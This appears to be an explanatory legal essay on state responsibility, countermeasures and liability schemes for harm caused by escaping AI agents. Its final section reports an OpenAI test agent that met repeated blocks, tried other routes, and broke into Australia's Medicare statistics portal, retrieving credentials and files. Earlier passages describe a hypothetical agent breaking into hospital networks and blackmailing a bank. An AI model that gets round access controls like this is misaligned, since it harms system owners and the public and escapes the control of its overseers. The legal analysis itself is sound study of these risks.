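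The ICJ was more generous to the injured state in *Armed Activities* (2022), when it decided what Uganda owed for its conduct in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri, and an occupying power must be vigilant in preventing violence by others, including rebel groups. The Court therefore required Uganda to prove that a particular injury in Ituri was not caused by its failure as an occupier. Outside Ituri, the Congo bore the ordinary burden of proof. The Court awarded it nothing for damage there by rebel groups that Uganda did not control, but awarded reparation for damage caused by Uganda's unlawful support of armed groups.

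B will argue that the burden should be reversed here too, since A has even more control over its own territory than Uganda had over Ituri. A will answer that the Court reversed the burden because of an occupier's special position, and that in *Corfu Channel* it refused to shift the burden on the basis of territorial control. B could reply that *Corfu Channel* concerned proof of the breach, while the Ituri rule concerned proof of what caused an injury after the Court had already found a breach. That distinction is sound, and it would be fair to ask a government that failed to supervise its laboratory to show that supervision would have made no difference. But the Court has not extended the rule beyond occupation. It said only that the causal link may vary with the rule a state has broken and with the nature and extent of the injury.

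The 2022 judgment also shows that a court can award compensation for damage that is real but hard to measure. The Congo claimed more than $11 billion, and the court awarded it $325 million. According to a law firm's note, Fietta's *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million*, the award reflected the uncertainty that came with a lower standard of proof. Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* gives the payment schedule as $65 million a year for five years, ending on 1 September 2026. B might prefer a smaller sum of this kind to a trial about the cause of every postponed operation.

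In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court kept its causation test of a sufficiently direct and certain link and called it flexible enough for climate change. It treated whether human emissions caused a particular event or trend as a scientific question, while the share of the damage caused by a particular state depends on the facts of each case. The Court accepted that the link is more tenuous than for local pollution, but did not accept that it is impossible to prove. A state that wants reparation must still prove damage.

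The hospital case is usually closer to local pollution, because one agent entered one network and left timestamped records. It would be more like climate change if several published models had helped to produce the agent, or if thousands of agents from different countries had together slowed B's networks.

### Does the agent's own choice break the link?

A may argue that its failure did not cause the damage because the agent decided for itself to enter the hospital. Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, rejects this argument when a state deploys the AI tool itself. He asks whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable at the time of deployment. In his view, if a state releases an AI tool without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision, harm from its predictable behaviour should count as foreseeable. He compares this with Stuxnet, malicious software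 that reportedly targeted specific industrial control systems but spread well beyond them.

Marques applies the same reasoning to interference by outsiders. Specialists know that attackers can feed a model corrupted data or trick it with misleading inputs, so a state that ignored those risks could not easily blame the attacker. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal chain.

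A did not deploy the agent, but B can make a stronger argument against a state that merely failed to supervise. The reason for supervising the laboratory was that its agent might choose a harmful course. If that choice broke the causal link, breaching a duty to guard against such choices could almost never lead to compensation. *Corfu Channel* supports B even where the intervening choice is human and deliberate, because somebody intentionally laid the mines and the Court still held that Albania owed compensation for the damage.

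The link weakens as events become harder to foresee. A regulator that knows a laboratory is testing agents on hacking should foresee break-ins, stolen passwords and disabled computers. It is less clear that the regulator should foresee a copy of the agent using stolen patient records to blackmail a bank months later. Marques's test sensibly depends on the kind of harm, so A need not have predicted the agent's route through the hospital's network, only that the agent might break into networks and damage them.

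The victim's own conduct can reduce the award. Under Article 39 of the ILC Articles, a court takes into account any wilful or negligent contribution to the injury by the injured state or by a person for whom it seeks reparation. If the hospital had protected its main server with an easily guessed password, A might owe less. B may also lose compensation for losses it could have avoided by taking reasonable steps once it knew of the attack.

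### What the responsible state owes

Once B has proved a breach, Article 30 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) first requires A to end the breach if it is continuing. A must also give assurances and guarantees that it will not happen again, if the circumstances require them. If the agent is still active, A must use its powers over the laboratory to stop it and supply the technical details that B's engineers need. These steps may matter more to B than money, and B does not have to prove causation to demand them.

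Guarantees are meant to prevent another escape. B might ask A to adopt reporting rules or create an authority that can halt a test. Courts tend to be cautious about telling a state what laws to pass. *LaGrand*, a 2001 case, concerned two German brothers whom Arizona had executed without telling them of their right to consular help. The ICJ held that an American programme to inform officials of that right met Germany's request for a general assurance. A would probably satisfy a court by presenting a credible reform of its own.

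Article 31 requires full reparation for the injury the wrongful act caused, "whether material or moral". In the *Factory at Chorzów* case in 1928, the Permanent Court of International Justice described the aim as restoring, as far as possible, the situation that would probably have existed without the wrong. Restitution comes first, and A might make it by having the laboratory return or delete copied patient records and provide any keys needed to unlock the hospital's files. Compensation under Article 36 covers any remaining damage that can be assessed in money, including lost profits if B can establish them. B's claim would include repairs, the cost of moving patients, and payments for deaths and injuries. An apology or an acknowledgement of the breach may be appropriate for injury that neither restitution nor compensation makes good.

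States that suffered no damage can sometimes make a claim too. Article 48 allows this if the broken obligation protects a collective interest of a group of states, or is owed to the international community as a whole. The Gambia sued Myanmar on this basis in 2019, under the Genocide Convention, over the treatment of the Rohingya, and the ICJ confirmed in 2022 that it could sue without having suffered special injury. Such a state may demand that the wrong stop, ask for guarantees that it will not be repeated, and seek reparation for the victims, but not for itself.

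An ordinary failure to protect B's hospital is a matter between A and B, so a third state would probably have no claim under Article 48. It might have one if A had also broken a human rights treaty to which A and the third state both belonged. Article 48 could matter much more for an AI system that endangered everybody. No state is specially injured by a risk of human extinction before the harm occurs, so a claim that any interested state can bring may be the only kind that could come in time. In its climate opinion, the Court said that states owe obligations to protect the climate system to the international community as a whole, but no court has said the same of a duty to control AI.

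### Why a court may be out of reach

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. They may consent for the particular case, through a clause in a treaty, or by a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction over future disputes with other states that have done the same. Just over seventy states have such declarations in force, many with exceptions.

The United States and China, which host most of the leading AI developers, do not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States accepted it in 1946, with reservations, but gave notice of withdrawal in October 1985, after the Court ruled that it could hear Nicaragua's case. It has since left two protocols that allowed lawsuits over the treatment of consulates and embassies, in 2005 and 2018. In 1972 the People's Republic of China declined to recognise the previous Chinese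 government's declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, and it has never made its own. It usually opts out of treaty clauses that refer disputes to the Court, and it refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea.

Some treaties still give the Court jurisdiction over the United States, but none clearly covers an escaped AI agent. The main cybercrime treaties deal with criminal offences and police co-operation, and Just Security notes that they do little about state responsibility. B would also have trouble enforcing a judgment. When the United States did not comply with the 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's favour, Nicaragua went to the Security Council. The United States vetoed a resolution calling for full compliance, and China has the same veto power.

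B may have a better chance of suing another host. The United Kingdom and many European states have accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, with various exceptions, so B might be able to sue one of them over its own failures if the servers were there. The UN General Assembly could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on states' duties over AI, as it did on climate change. That would not need A's consent. The opinion would not bind A or award B anything, but it could settle whether the duty of due diligence applies.

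### Countermeasures

B can put pressure on A without going to court. It may always use retorsion, meaning unfriendly steps that break no obligation, such as expelling A's diplomats or, if no trade agreement forbids it, excluding the laboratory's products from its market. B needs no proof of a breach to take these steps, and they will often be its safest response.

A countermeasure is an act that would be unlawful if A had not committed a wrong first. B might suspend a treaty right that lets A's airlines land, or stop sharing data that an agreement obliges it to share. Article 49 permits countermeasures only against the responsible state and only to make it comply with its obligations, not to punish it. They must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. B can take countermeasures over A's failure to prevent harm even if the laboratory's conduct is not attributable to A, since the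 failure is itself A's wrong.

Under Article 50, countermeasures may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, so B could not respond to the attack by shutting down a hospital in A. Article 51 requires them to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights involved. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal found that the United States had not acted disproportionately when it moved to stop Air France's flights to Los Angeles in a dispute over an American airline's service to Paris. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately by diverting most of the Danube after Hungary abandoned their joint dam project.

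Under Article 52, B must call on A to comply, notify A of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate before it acts. It may skip the notice and the offer for urgent countermeasures needed to preserve its rights. Several governments want more freedom to respond to cyber operations. Britain's Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion does not always have to give prior notice, since a warning might expose sensitive capabilities. B must suspend its countermeasures if the wrong has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions, and Article 53 requires B to end them once A has complied.

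The greatest risk for B is taking countermeasures against a state that did nothing wrong. According to the Commission's commentary, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so B would itself be responsible for that mistake. Before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, a government that retaliated might have chosen the wrong country.

B's engineers may want to enter the server from which the agent is attacking and delete the agent. If the server is in A and A has broken its duty, B could defend this as a countermeasure, but deleting the agent solves the problem directly and does little to induce A to comply. If the server is in D, which has only just heard of the agent, B cannot take countermeasures because D has done no wrong. The better argument is necessity, one of the six circumstances that preclude wrongfulness. Under Article 25, B could rely on necessity if breaking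 into the server was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and if the intrusion did not seriously damage an essential interest of D. A working hospital network could count as an essential interest. B could not rely on necessity if D's officials would have switched off the server after a telephone call, because the intrusion would not have been the only way to stop the attack.

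Governments disagree about whether other states may take countermeasures on B's behalf. Article 54 leaves the question open, referring only to "lawful measures" by states entitled to claim under Article 48. Estonia's president argued in 2019 that states not directly injured may use countermeasures to support a victim of a cyber operation. France rejected that view the same year. The dispute matters most to small states with little trade to suspend as a countermeasure.

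### Why a failure of diligence does not justify force

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, but Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A's failure to supervise a laboratory is not an armed attack, however serious the consequences. B's right to use force in self-defence depends on whether somebody has committed such an attack and, if so, whether B can lawfully respond on A's territory.

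In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ distinguished armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from lesser ones by their scale and effects. It held that a state can commit an armed attack through irregular forces if it sends them to carry out armed acts as grave as an attack by regular troops, or if it has "substantial involvement" in such acts, a phrase from the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression. The Court decided that giving rebels weapons or logistical support was not enough. Two of the dissenting judges, Stephen Schwebel and Sir Robert Jennings, thought this too narrow, and Jennings warned that it could leave victims of such support without lawful protection. But they were discussing deliberate help to fighters, and even on their view a government that merely neglected its laboratories would not be substantially involved in an attack.

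The result would be different if A's own ministry had sent the agent to disable B's hospitals, because the attack would then be A's act. Marques reports that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States assess cyber operations primarily by their consequences, so one that caused deaths or severely disrupted critical infrastructure might be a use of force. Whether a hospital outage was grave enough to be an armed attack would depend on how many people it harmed and how badly.

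It is doubtful that an accidental escape can be an armed attack. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ rejected American claims that Iranian mines and a missile amounted to armed attacks, partly for lack of evidence that the incidents had been aimed specifically at the United States. Marques thinks international law is giving less weight to intention and more to effects, which would help B. His argument is convincing for a state that deploys a dangerous tool and then claims not to have meant the result. It is less convincing for a laboratory accident, because self-defence exists to stop an attacker and the laboratory may be as anxious as B to stop the agent.

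B might also argue that many small intrusions together amount to an armed attack. Just Security notes that the ICJ has considered whether a series of incidents could qualify collectively, and that Austria, Belgium, France and Singapore have endorsed this approach for cyber operations. It traces the approach to Article 15 of the ILC Articles, which covers wrongs consisting of a series of actions or omissions. The Commission's commentary links Article 15 to obligations concerning systematic conduct, such as the ban on genocide, but Just Security argues for a wider reading because tribunals have applied the idea to gradual expropriation and other wrongs. Even on the wider reading, the incidents must be connected. A hundred unrelated escapes from A's laboratories might show a pattern of poor regulation, but they would not be a single campaign against B.

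Some governments claim a right to use force against a private group abroad when the state where it operates is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States relied on this claim in September 2014 when it struck the Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent. Supporters point out that Article 51 does not say who must carry out the armed attack, and that the Security Council referred to self-defence after a private group committed the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also argue that a state should not have to endure repeated attacks because its neighbour is weak.

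Opponents reply that a strike on the group is also a strike on the territory of a state that may have done nothing wrong. The test lets the state that wants to attack judge whether its neighbour has done enough, and in practice only powerful states can use it. Mexico and Brazil have criticised the doctrine at the UN, and many other governments have never endorsed it. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied West Bank, the ICJ described self-defence as a response to an armed attack by one state against another. In 2005 it rejected Uganda's plea of self-defence against the Congo because the rebel attacks on Uganda were not attributable to the Congo. The Court left open whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Two judges, Bruno Simma and Pieter Kooijmans, thought it should have said yes.

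B would have difficulty using the doctrine against A even if a court accepted it. The doctrine was developed for armed groups that intend to attack again, and it still requires an armed attack. Force in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Bombing a data centre in A would not stop copies of the agent elsewhere, might kill technicians who were trying to shut it down, and would be unnecessary if A could cut off the power when B asked.

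## Can a host state owe compensation without having broken any rule?

B can sue A or take countermeasures only if A has broken an obligation. Suppose A has not. It licensed the laboratory, had engineers check the test environment, and kept an official on duty who ordered a shutdown and warned B within an hour of learning of the escape. The agent got out through a flaw that no specialist had noticed, and B's hospitals lost their computers for weeks. Under the ILC Articles, A owes B nothing, however many patients died, because the size of the loss matters only if there is a breach. In 2011, ITLOS's seabed chamber accepted the same result for deep-sea mining, although it meant that some damage might go uncompensated.

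This seems hard on B, which earned nothing from the laboratory. In a few fields, treaties require compensation even when no one has broken a rule. If a satellite falls on another country, the state that launched it pays. If a reactor leaks, the company that runs it pays first, and some governments have promised to add public money.

### Private companies in space

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to let them in. It allows companies to operate in space but makes their states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state, according to the text given in the Space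 Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*.

On the traditional reading of Article VI, a space company's conduct counts as its state's conduct, without proof of instructions or control. An article on Völkerrechtsblog describes a rival reading, under which a state answers only for activities that the general rules already attribute to it. The rival reading is hard to reconcile with the wording, because the general rules would have applied without Article VI and the drafters expressly mentioned private bodies. Under a similar rule for AI, read the traditional way, B would not have to prove that A controlled the laboratory, but it would still have to identify an obligation that the laboratory's conduct had broken.

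Article VII of the same treaty goes further, making a state liable for damage its space objects cause. The encyclopaedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* notes that Article VII does not explicitly require fault, or even a wrongful act. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, which supplied the details, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For damage in space, it pays only if it was at fault, since everybody there has accepted some risk.

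McGill University's *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* defines a launching state as one that launches an object or procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. One satellite can therefore have several launching states, and the victim may claim the whole sum from any of them. Damage means death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property. According to the Space Studies Institute, a launching state escapes absolute liability only to the extent that the claimant state, or someone it represents, caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence.

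The victim's government presents the claim through diplomatic channels, so nobody has to sue in the launching state's courts. If the two governments cannot agree within a year, either may ask for a claims commission, but the commission's decision is binding only if both governments agreed to that beforehand.

### The satellite that fell on Canada

Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet government had given no warning. Later that day the Soviet ambassador said that any surviving parts might come down near the Aleutian Islands and cause only insignificant pollution. All but two of the fragments that searchers recovered were radioactive, some lethally so.

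The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost Canada nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, according to its statement of claim in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). According to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, Canada left out what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway, and did not ask for interest. It made the claim in March 1979, and negotiations began almost a year later. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and a little over a fifth of Canada's costs, without expressly acknowledging liability.

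The debris had not hit anybody or destroyed a building, so Canada had to explain what the damage was. It argued that radioactive material had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that international law had obliged it to clean up to limit the harm. The settlement left open whether Canada was right. B could make much the same argument about hospital computers that its engineers had to wipe and rebuild.

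Canada also argued that absolute liability had become a general principle of law for all activities with a high degree of risk. This argument would help B more than anything else in the claim, since no liability treaty covers AI. But it is weak authority, because it comes from a claimant's own pleading and the Soviet Union paid without conceding it. In 2006 the International Law Commission reviewed the existing liability schemes and concluded that states had accepted liability themselves "essentially in the case of outer space activities".

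Identifying the source of the harm was easier for Canada than it would be for B, because a recovered fragment had Cyrillic lettering on it and Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs.

### Reactors and their operators

In the 1950s American companies hesitated to build nuclear reactors because one accident could cost more than they owned. As Tran recounts, Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act required operators to buy private insurance, up to about $65 million, and the federal government guaranteed additional coverage above that.

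European and other states adopted the same layered approach in the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Victims need not prove fault. They can claim only against the operator, even if a supplier's defective part caused the accident, and only in one country, normally the one where the accident happened. The operator must carry insurance, and claims expire after a fixed time. Under the revised Paris rules, the limit is ten years for property damage and thirty for personal injury, which has the longer limit because cancers can take decades to appear.

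The revised Paris scheme, with its supplementary convention, compensates victims in three layers. The operator covers at least €700 million, the state where the reactor stands provides up to €500 million more from public funds, and the member states together contribute another €300 million, for a total of €1.5 billion. The host state thus pays without having done anything wrong, but only after the operator's money has run out and only up to a ceiling.

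Channelling is the legal rule that sends every claim to the operator. It spares victims from having to work out which of twenty contractors made the mistake. Germany and Austria objected during the drafting of the Paris Convention that it also frees careless people from liability. If the rule applied to the Irregular tests, a contractor that left an internet connection open would owe the victims nothing, and the developer would owe all the compensation.

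The schemes also protect only people in countries that have joined them. Until a 1988 protocol linked the Paris and Vienna conventions, victims in a country that had joined one had no automatic claim for an accident in a country that had joined the other.

### What states did after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and contaminated much of Europe. Detectors at a Swedish power station raised the alarm two days later, before Moscow had announced anything. The Soviet Union belonged to neither nuclear liability convention. That May, experts told the Los Angeles Times (*Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*) that other countries were unlikely to recover their losses, although *Corfu Channel*, *Trail Smelter* and Cosmos 954 offered arguments for compensation. They thought the Soviet government might pay something to improve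 its image, but it did not.

The Soviet Union may have broken international law over Chernobyl. Its silence after the accident resembled Albania's about the mines in the Corfu Channel, and Malone records in *The Chernobyl Accident* that many people had worried about graphite reactors before one exploded. Even so, no government brought a formal claim, though some, including Britain's, reserved the right to. West Germany paid its own farmers for spoiled crops, and Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some upland farms until 2012. Governments with their own reactors probably did not want to establish that a state must pay for fallout.

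By the end of September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, states had adopted two conventions, on early notification of nuclear accidents and on assistance after them. Compensation took much longer. Bellona (2005), an environmental organisation, notes that Russia signed the Vienna Convention in May 1996, ten years after the accident. Russia ratified it only in 2005. That convention makes operators pay. No treaty that followed Chernobyl made a state absolutely liable in the way the Liability Convention does.

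The Chernobyl precedent suggests that a serious AI escape would soon lead to an agreement to report escapes, but that compensation would take much longer.

### The 2006 principles

The International Law Commission has worked on this gap for all hazardous activities, not only satellites and reactors. Under an earlier draft, published by the United Nations, a state's freedom to allow risky activities was not unlimited and might "give rise to liability for compensation or other relief", even though the activities remained lawful. By the end of its work, the Commission had shifted most of the burden to companies.

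The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) start from the case where a state has met its duty of prevention and an accident happens anyway. The Commission's two examples are precautions that proved inadequate and a risk that nobody could identify when the state authorised the activity. The flaw in A's test environment fits both examples.

The state of origin should make sure that victims receive "prompt and adequate compensation". It should make the operator liable without proof of fault, though the liability may have limits and exceptions, and require insurance or other financial security. If that money is not enough, the state should make sure that more is available, and the principles suggest industry or state funds. Victims abroad should have the same access to the state's courts as its own citizens.

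The principles are not binding. The Commission wrote them as recommendations, partly because harmonising national laws would have been difficult, and did not try to say which of them were already customary law. Pemmaraju, who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the UN General Assembly took note of them.

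Like the Prevention Articles of 2001, they also cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. But once an activity qualifies, the definition of damage helps B because it includes the cost of reasonable response measures, such as flying in engineers to rebuild the hospitals' systems.

The International Law Commission defines the operator as whoever commands or controls the activity when the accident happens. If an AI agent escapes during a laboratory's test, the better view is that the laboratory is the operator, because the activity is the test, which the laboratory commanded when the agent got out. The laboratory might object that nobody was in command of the escaped agent, but the Commission's commentary supports the broader reading by including anyone who exercises overall supervision and benefits from the activity. If a criminal later found a copy of the agent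 and put it to work, the criminal would be the operator of that new activity.

### The hospital's bill

Suppose the outage costs B €1 billion. Of this, €800 million is for deaths, injuries, ruined equipment and emergency repairs, and €200 million is income that the hospitals' suppliers lost while nobody could place orders. Liability schemes usually exclude or restrict claims for lost income when the claimant suffered no injury or property damage, so the table divides only the €800 million. It assumes that A was careful, that B belongs to whatever scheme applies, and, for the 2006 principles, that A's law caps the laboratory's liability at €300 million.

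| Model | Laboratory pays | A pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | Whatever a national court awards | Nothing |
| Space | Whatever A recovers from it under A's own law | €800 million |
| Nuclear (revised Paris scheme) | €700 million | €100 million |
| 2006 principles | €300 million | Should ensure that the other €500 million is available |

The space model is the best for B, because A would owe compensation even if the laboratory went bankrupt. If the servers were in C, as in the example with three hosts, C would probably count as a launching state too, and B could claim the full amount from either. D would not be a launching state, because the agent only copied itself there. But B would depend on A's willingness to settle, and Canada's experience suggests that B might receive half of what it claimed after three years.

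Under the nuclear model, B's patients would recover the same €800 million, mostly from an insurer and through A's courts. In a larger disaster with €2 billion in eligible losses, the three layers would pay up to their ceiling of €1.5 billion, and the victims would bear the rest unless A's law made the operator liable for more.

The 2006 principles would give B the least certainty. If A had never passed the law they recommend, B could criticise A for failing to do so but could not sue over it.

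None of these models would cover the theft of patient records, and neither would the Prevention Articles, because copying a file injures nobody and destroys no property.

### Proposals for weapons and AI

The most developed argument for making states pay concerns weapons. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) considers autonomous weapons that select their own targets and may destroy a village without anyone having intended it or acted recklessly, in which case no one would be guilty of a war crime. She proposes holding the state that fields the weapon strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, subject to a defence if the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

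She gives two main reasons. First, it would be nearly impossible to show which programmer, manufacturer or commander had failed to take care. Second, a state that must pay only when it is careless can field as many dangerous weapons as it likes, as long as it handles each one properly. If it must pay for every accident, it also has to consider how many to use.

Crootof thinks states object less to paying than to accepting blame. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after its Aegis combat system labelled the plane a fighter. The United States soon offered money to the families and in 1996 agreed to pay $61.8 million, but never admitted fault.

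Crootof's 2016 proposal removes the need to prove fault but still requires a wrong, because a war tort is a serious violation of the laws of war. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) goes further and would have states pay for lawful acts in war that harm civilians. Neither version covers a private laboratory, because both depend on the state having chosen to use force. The argument would apply quite well to a ministry that ran its own agents, or to AISI, but poorly to a government that had only licensed the test.

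Tran examines a different approach, a common fund with many contributors. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international bodies set up schemes that compensated people injured by vaccines regardless of fault, including in countries with weak courts. Unlike the space and nuclear models, a similar fund for AI could pay a hospital when nobody can establish whose agent attacked it. Tran does not propose a specific design, and doubts that taxpayers should underwrite commercial AI as they did vaccines. The case for public money is stronger where a government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it, for example through a joint development project.

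Other proposals would put the cost on companies. In November 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, called on governments to make AI firms buy the kind of insurance that nuclear operators carry. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American courts should apply the rule they use for blasting with dynamite, under which a company pays for the harm however careful it was. The company hosting a model and the user running it might each be liable for the whole loss. Porcaro concedes that courts developed this rule for physical harm and that it may not cover stolen data.

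None of the following official texts would make a careful host state pay another state. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and requires no proof of fault, but it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, so the patients might claim but the hospital could not. An agent that escaped during a test before release would normally fall outside it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires remedies for human rights violations, but not compensation for accidents that violate no rights.

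### Who would pay, and who would agree

Insurers work best with losses that are predictable and do not all arrive at once. Tran notes that Lloyd's and others have begun to sell cover for some AI failures, such as a chatbot's false statements. An agent that copies itself into hospitals in ten countries is a much worse risk, because one event produces all the claims and there is little history to use in setting a price. The nuclear industry had the same problem and dealt with it through liability ceilings and public money. Someone still has to bear a loss that no insurer will cover, so the objection is a reason to limit what companies must insure, but not to leave the whole loss with B.

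A more serious objection is that a laboratory will take less care if its government pays for the harm. Its shareholders would keep the profits while taxpayers bore the losses, and governments might compete to offer the most generous cover. This danger is real, but its size depends on whether the state or the company bears the loss after the victim has been paid. The United States, a launching state under the Liability Convention, requires commercial launch companies to insure against claims by others, up to $500 million. The government may cover a further amount above that if Congress provides the money. A could similarly pay B at once and then recover the money from the laboratory, and it could charge the laboratory more for the riskiest tests.

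Channelling liability to the laboratory would rightly leave it with the incentive to prevent harm, but Tran points out that AI has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear reactor's operator. Although a large developer could pay compensation, a start-up that had adapted somebody else's open model could not, and it would be harsh to make the original developer pay for harm caused by changes it never saw. This is less of a problem for escapes during testing, because one company usually chooses the model, the task and what the model can access.

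The hardest obstacle to an agreement on liability is political, because states that host many laboratories would mainly pay compensation while those that host none would mainly receive it. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement difficult, and China has joined neither the Paris nor the Vienna convention.

The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted absolute liability for satellites in the middle of the Cold War, so rivalry alone does not explain the reluctance. Few states were launching anything then, accidents on the ground were rare, and debris from either country could land on the other. AI systems already escape from tests more often than satellites fall on people. An agreement limited to tests of unreleased agents with their safeguards switched off would require much less of the leading states than one covering every AI product, and it would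 include the hospital case.

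## How would the rules apply to the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal?

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got into an Australian government statistics server. Cyprus Mail reported that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. As in the hospital case, a private company ran the agent and nobody there had asked it to break in. But this agent did not disable a hospital and, as far as investigators know, did not harm any patients.

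### From the task to the tabled documents

When OpenAI trains and evaluates its models, it gives them research questions on many subjects, which they are supposed to answer from published statistics. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which draws on the company's statement, one task in June was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model was an experimental one that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products.

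The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), a transcript of Anthony Albanese's remarks to reporters in New York, dates the agent's run to 18 June. The agent met repeated blocks, tried other ways to get the information and gained unauthorised access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, puts the intrusion at about 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was late morning on 18 June in California. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

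Inside the portal, the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI's review found no sign that it had reached individual patients' records. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the portal held only aggregated data, with no medical histories or bank details. Albanese said the evidence so far showed no wider compromise of Services Australia's network.

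OpenAI's agents had also used other Australian sites. They obtained configuration data and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau's system. In Victoria they queried a health reporting system, and OpenAI said it was unclear how much of that information should have been accessible to outsiders. When the government announced the incident on 24 September, Marles said the activity on three other sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

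OpenAI did not notice the intrusion when it happened. It began reviewing old runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. It wrote that the review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but later contradicted this in a statement. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

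Albanese told reporters that he had spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and had called the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable. He set up a taskforce to review the incident and consider whether anyone had committed an offence. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

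A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email. He said the company had not gone straight to ministers because staff had treated the matter as technical, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

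On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, mandatory security standards and independent assessments of models by its AI Safety Institute. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, companies would also have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The government has not released the full review. It intends to bring the standards to parliament in 2027, and there was still no bill at the start of December. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request, and these supply much of the chronology.

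### Did the intrusion break an obligation to Australia?

Even if American officials had run the agent themselves, it is doubtful that the United States would have wronged Australia. The agent used no force and coerced nobody, so its conduct would not have broken the bans on force and intervention. Australia could still argue that its sovereignty was violated, but governments disagree about whether one state violates another's sovereignty merely by getting into a computer there.

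In 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that remote operations on computers in another state do not in themselves violate international law, though some could be unlawful. He said this is clearest where the effects are minimal. The British view leads to the same result here because it requires coercion. On the French view, the access would probably be a violation, since the agent penetrated a government system and left something behind.

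The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* does not settle the point either. It treats physical damage as a violation of sovereignty and says a loss of function can be one, but it records disagreement about lesser effects such as altering data. It also says that a state may not interfere with another's inherently governmental functions, and gives the delivery of social services as an example. Australia could argue that Medicare is such a service. But the agent entered a statistics portal, not the system that pays for treatment, and there is no public evidence that it interrupted the portal. Copying files looks more like espionage, which the manual does not treat as unlawful in itself.

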